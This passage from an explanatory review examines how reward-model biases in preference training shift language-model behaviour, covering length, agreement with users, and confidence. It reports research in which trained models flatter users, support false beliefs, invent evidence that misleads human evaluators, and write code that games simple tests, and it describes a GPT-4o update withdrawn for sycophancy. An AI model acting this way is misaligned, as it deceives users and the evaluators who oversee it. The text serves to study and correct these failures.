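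The 2% is a rough estimate because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and 15% of the gain remained.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting model's answers, which averaged only 118 tokens, to the starting model's 56% of the time. The model trained on the full reward wrote much longer answers, but judges preferred them to the starting model's only 58% of the time.

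The drift formula suggests why training changes response length so easily. The covariance for length is its variance multiplied by the slope of the overrating. Suppose the reward model overrates each extra 100 words by 0.5 points and b is 1. The average response then grows by 12.5 words if lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, and by 50 words if the standard deviation is 100. Because lengths vary widely, even light training can change the average noticeably.

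More recent reward models don't always favour padding, as Fein and colleagues' tests on maths solutions showed.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the reward model used for Claude 2 and got mixed results. During reinforcement learning, the language model's feedback on a text increasingly matched whether the user liked it, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating the user's mistake became less common when the researchers used the same reward model to select the best of up to 32 responses from another language model. The drift formula is consistent with this difference, since the covariance depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as on the scores.

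In a harder test, a language model told to defend users' misconceptions generated 4,096 responses to each one. For the most difficult misconceptions, the response the reward model ranked highest still supported the false belief about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

The 2026 evidence is divided on whether preference training causes sycophancy, though many researchers have blamed it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After the previous stage, in which the models learned to imitate example responses, they already had at least 92% of their later score.

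These models learned from preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the study doesn't directly test drift caused by reward scores. It may also understate the indirect influence of preferences. If other chatbots wrote some of the example responses, their earlier preference training could have made those responses more agreeable.

Three of the four increases were in one model, OLMo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces a rise in sycophancy to that model's preference stage. When the researchers trained only on the chosen responses, sycophancy rose less than half as much, so the contrast with rejected responses matters. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, which suggests that developers can't rely on deleting the most flattering pairs.

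The preference data do not always favour flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An average effect of agreement would combine those cases with cases where agreement is harmful.

### Persuasion without accuracy

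The most worrying case for a developer is a reward model that matches its raters well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after |
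|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, simple automatic tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. On questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the second reward model. The trained model learned to invent or select evidence for its answers. In programming, it wrote harder-to-read code that passed simple tests but failed others.

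The programming reward came from passing the two simplest tests, not from a trained reward model. These tests imitated the few that evaluators usually wrote themselves. The reward's correlation with human judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another, so the damage didn't require a large mismatch with the raters. The raters and the reward shared a weakness, which an effect gap can't detect.

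Later training doesn't always have this result. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) experimented with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a stronger reward model, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning left stated confidence and factual accuracy unchanged. But they didn't measure whether people found the wrong answers more convincing.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

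In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

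A developer can cause such a shift by changing the weights of the two signals alone. Suppose the main signal subtracts 0.5 points for excessive agreement and the thumbs signal adds 0.8. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined effect is −0.37. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is +0.02, so training starts to favour excessive agreement.

The thumbs signal may have accurately represented users' immediate reactions. If so, the fault lay in choosing that human judgment to train on rather than in failing to predict it. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It called this explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that tested the changes separately.

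OpenAI's checks also show how hard sycophancy is to notice. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when a developer corrects a single attribute. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting. At the highest penalty:

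- Average length was 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty.
- Average stated confidence was 0.84, up from 0.80, and it had become a poorer guide to whether the answer was correct.
- Accuracy on open-ended factual questions was 41%, down from 56%.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and neither did the measured rate of giving in to users.

The researchers call this reward bias substitution, because training found another way to raise the score. The drift formula shows one way it can happen. If the developer subtracts λ × length from the reward, the covariance for confidence becomes

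Cov(confidence, r) − λ × Cov(confidence, length).

If confident answers tend to be shorter, the second covariance is negative, so the length penalty makes confidence more common. At the highest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by an extra 0.8 points, regardless of how the reward model scored hedging before the penalty. Shorter answers also leave less room for intermediate reasoning, so part of the loss in accuracy may be unrelated to confidence.

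Agreement is another possible substitute. Lamparth and colleagues separately compared 14,375 AI replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, but they did not detect this in their training run.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can guarantee that a correction will work, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response. They construct four starting models for which the reward model, the correction and all the test scores are identical. After training, one model improves without acquiring another bias, one improves but acquires another bias, one gets worse because another bias replaces the original, and one gets worse because the correction went too far. An effect gap measured on a fixed set of edited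 pairs has the same limitation.

A developer can tell these outcomes apart only by examining responses selected or written under the corrected reward, and by measuring other attributes as well as the intended one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with all the evidence needed to show a clean success. For twelve, the evidence showed that quality improved after training but did not rule out a new bias.

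In their test, one published length correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all responses to a standard set of prompts. But among responses to the same prompt, the correction made all four recent reward models favour shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the overall figure was misleading.

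### Teaching a reward model to ignore an attribute

Another approach is to train the reward model so that an attribute can't influence its scores. To train what they call a causal reward model, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, group responses by the unwanted attribute, such as length, and add a term to the training loss that increases with the difference between the groups' score distributions. They compare the groups either across all responses (the unconditional version) or separately within the chosen and rejected responses (the conditional version).

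To test it on sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. They then trained language models on each kind of reward and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 responses for 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 62.6% with the unconditional version and 19.8% with the conditional one.

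The experiment shows that the method can weaken a planted association, but it is only indirect evidence about sycophancy. The user in the prompts always suggested the correct answer, so the phrase was true. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trained model would contradict a user who was wrong.

Accuracy results were also uneven. On film reviews where a topic such as music had become associated with positive opinions, the conditional version reduced the bias but lowered average accuracy on reviews without the topic from 74% to 61%. The unconditional version raised that accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy.

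Like adjusting a ranking for style, adding the extra term can also remove credit for real quality, such as the completeness of longer responses. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise the method for similar reasons. They instead make it harder to predict from the reward model's internal state how two responses differ in an attribute. They report better results than earlier methods for length, format and sycophancy, but their method can also remove credit for real quality when the attribute is tied to it.

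In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) retrain the reward model on counterfactual pairs that separate length from content. They reverse a pair's label when changing only the length usually reverses the reward model's choice, without asking people whether their own choices would change. All three methods risk overcorrection, as Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining did, because they aim to eliminate an attribute's effect on the score even when raters care about that attribute.

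Shapira and colleagues aim instead to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model, and they derive the smallest penalty on agreement that does this. In the example with a few exceptional agreeing answers, that penalty is zero at b = 5 and 1.1 points at b = 1, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

### Do measured gaps predict what a trained model does?

Reber and colleagues, who developed double rewriting, left open whether their estimates predict how a language model trained on the reward will behave. The best available evidence concerns the direction in which the model's behaviour drifts. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and had a language model write 64 responses agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user for each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses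 a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then used best-of-n selection on responses from a different language model. Selecting from more responses increased agreement on prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher, and reduced it on the other prompts. The score difference therefore predicted the direction of change even for this new model's responses.

This only partly answers the open question. The agreeing and correcting responses differed in more than agreement, so the difference in their scores was not an attribute effect. The researchers compared the reward model with the truth rather than with raters, so the difference was not an effect gap either. Best-of-n selection uses the scores directly, so it is an easier test than reinforcement learning.

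Ordinary accuracy also has some predictive value. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model and collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Of the measures tested, a reward model's accuracy on human preferences best predicted how popular its copy was. The correlation reached 0.80 when the accuracy score gave most weight to the categories of prompt where the reward model was least accurate. Because there were only nine reward models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.96.

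In one exception, a reward model was slightly less accurate on hard prompts than a simple rule based on length, yet its copy finished fourth out of nine. Popularity also doesn't show which attributes changed, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved of more answers but were also misled more often.

A direct test would measure effect gaps for several attributes on the starting model's own responses, then train the model at several optimization strengths and compare the predicted changes with the observed ones. Raters could provide a human baseline by picking the best of a few responses to each of the same prompts. The excess would be the difference between the reward model's selections and the raters'.

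### Ranking four mismatches

Confidence, agreement, formatting and politeness can each affect reward model scores and human preferences differently. No study has compared all four on one scale, measuring both the size of this difference and its effect on the trained model's behaviour, so any ranking of them is partly a judgment. The table lists the most damaging mismatch first and marks entries that are inferences.

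| Attribute | Gap between reward models and raters | Change in training | Harm per occurrence | Do people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Probably large for hedges (inference) | Rose under a length penalty | High when the answer is wrong | Often not |
| Agreement | Small on average for mild agreement | Mixed in experiments, large in one product | High when the user is wrong | Often not |
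| Formatting | Small in side-by-side tests | Probably early, since formats vary widely (inference) | Usually low (inference) | Usually (inference) |
| Politeness | Unknown | Unknown | Usually low (inference) | Sometimes (inference) |

Confidence ranks first because the gap between reward models and human raters may be large and the harm serious and hard to notice. Recent reward models penalise hedges even on questions they can't answer, and crowdworkers report fewer errors in assertive text. Hedges are also fairly rare, so training could remove most of them with little change in the overall statistics. The size of the gap is uncertain, however, because nobody has shown human raters the same hedged and plain answers that the reward models scored.

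Agreement with the user does at least as much harm when it reinforces a false belief or a bad decision, and it is the only one of the four mismatches known to have forced a developer to withdraw a product update. It ranks second here because raters and reward models seem to favour it about equally on average. Much of its damage probably comes from people liking agreement in the moment, so a reward model that matched their preferences more closely would not prevent that damage. A developer who trains on the ratings users give their own conversations has reason to rank it first.

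Formatting may change sooner than either, because a starting model already writes many answers with lists and many without. But an unnecessary list rarely misleads anyone, and users can see it and ask for plain text. Padding is similar, though the gap between human preferences and reward model scores is better established there, and correcting it carelessly can make a model overconfident. Politeness ranks last mainly because there is little evidence about it. It should rank much higher if a courteous tone makes people trust wrong answers, as the halo effect suggests it might.
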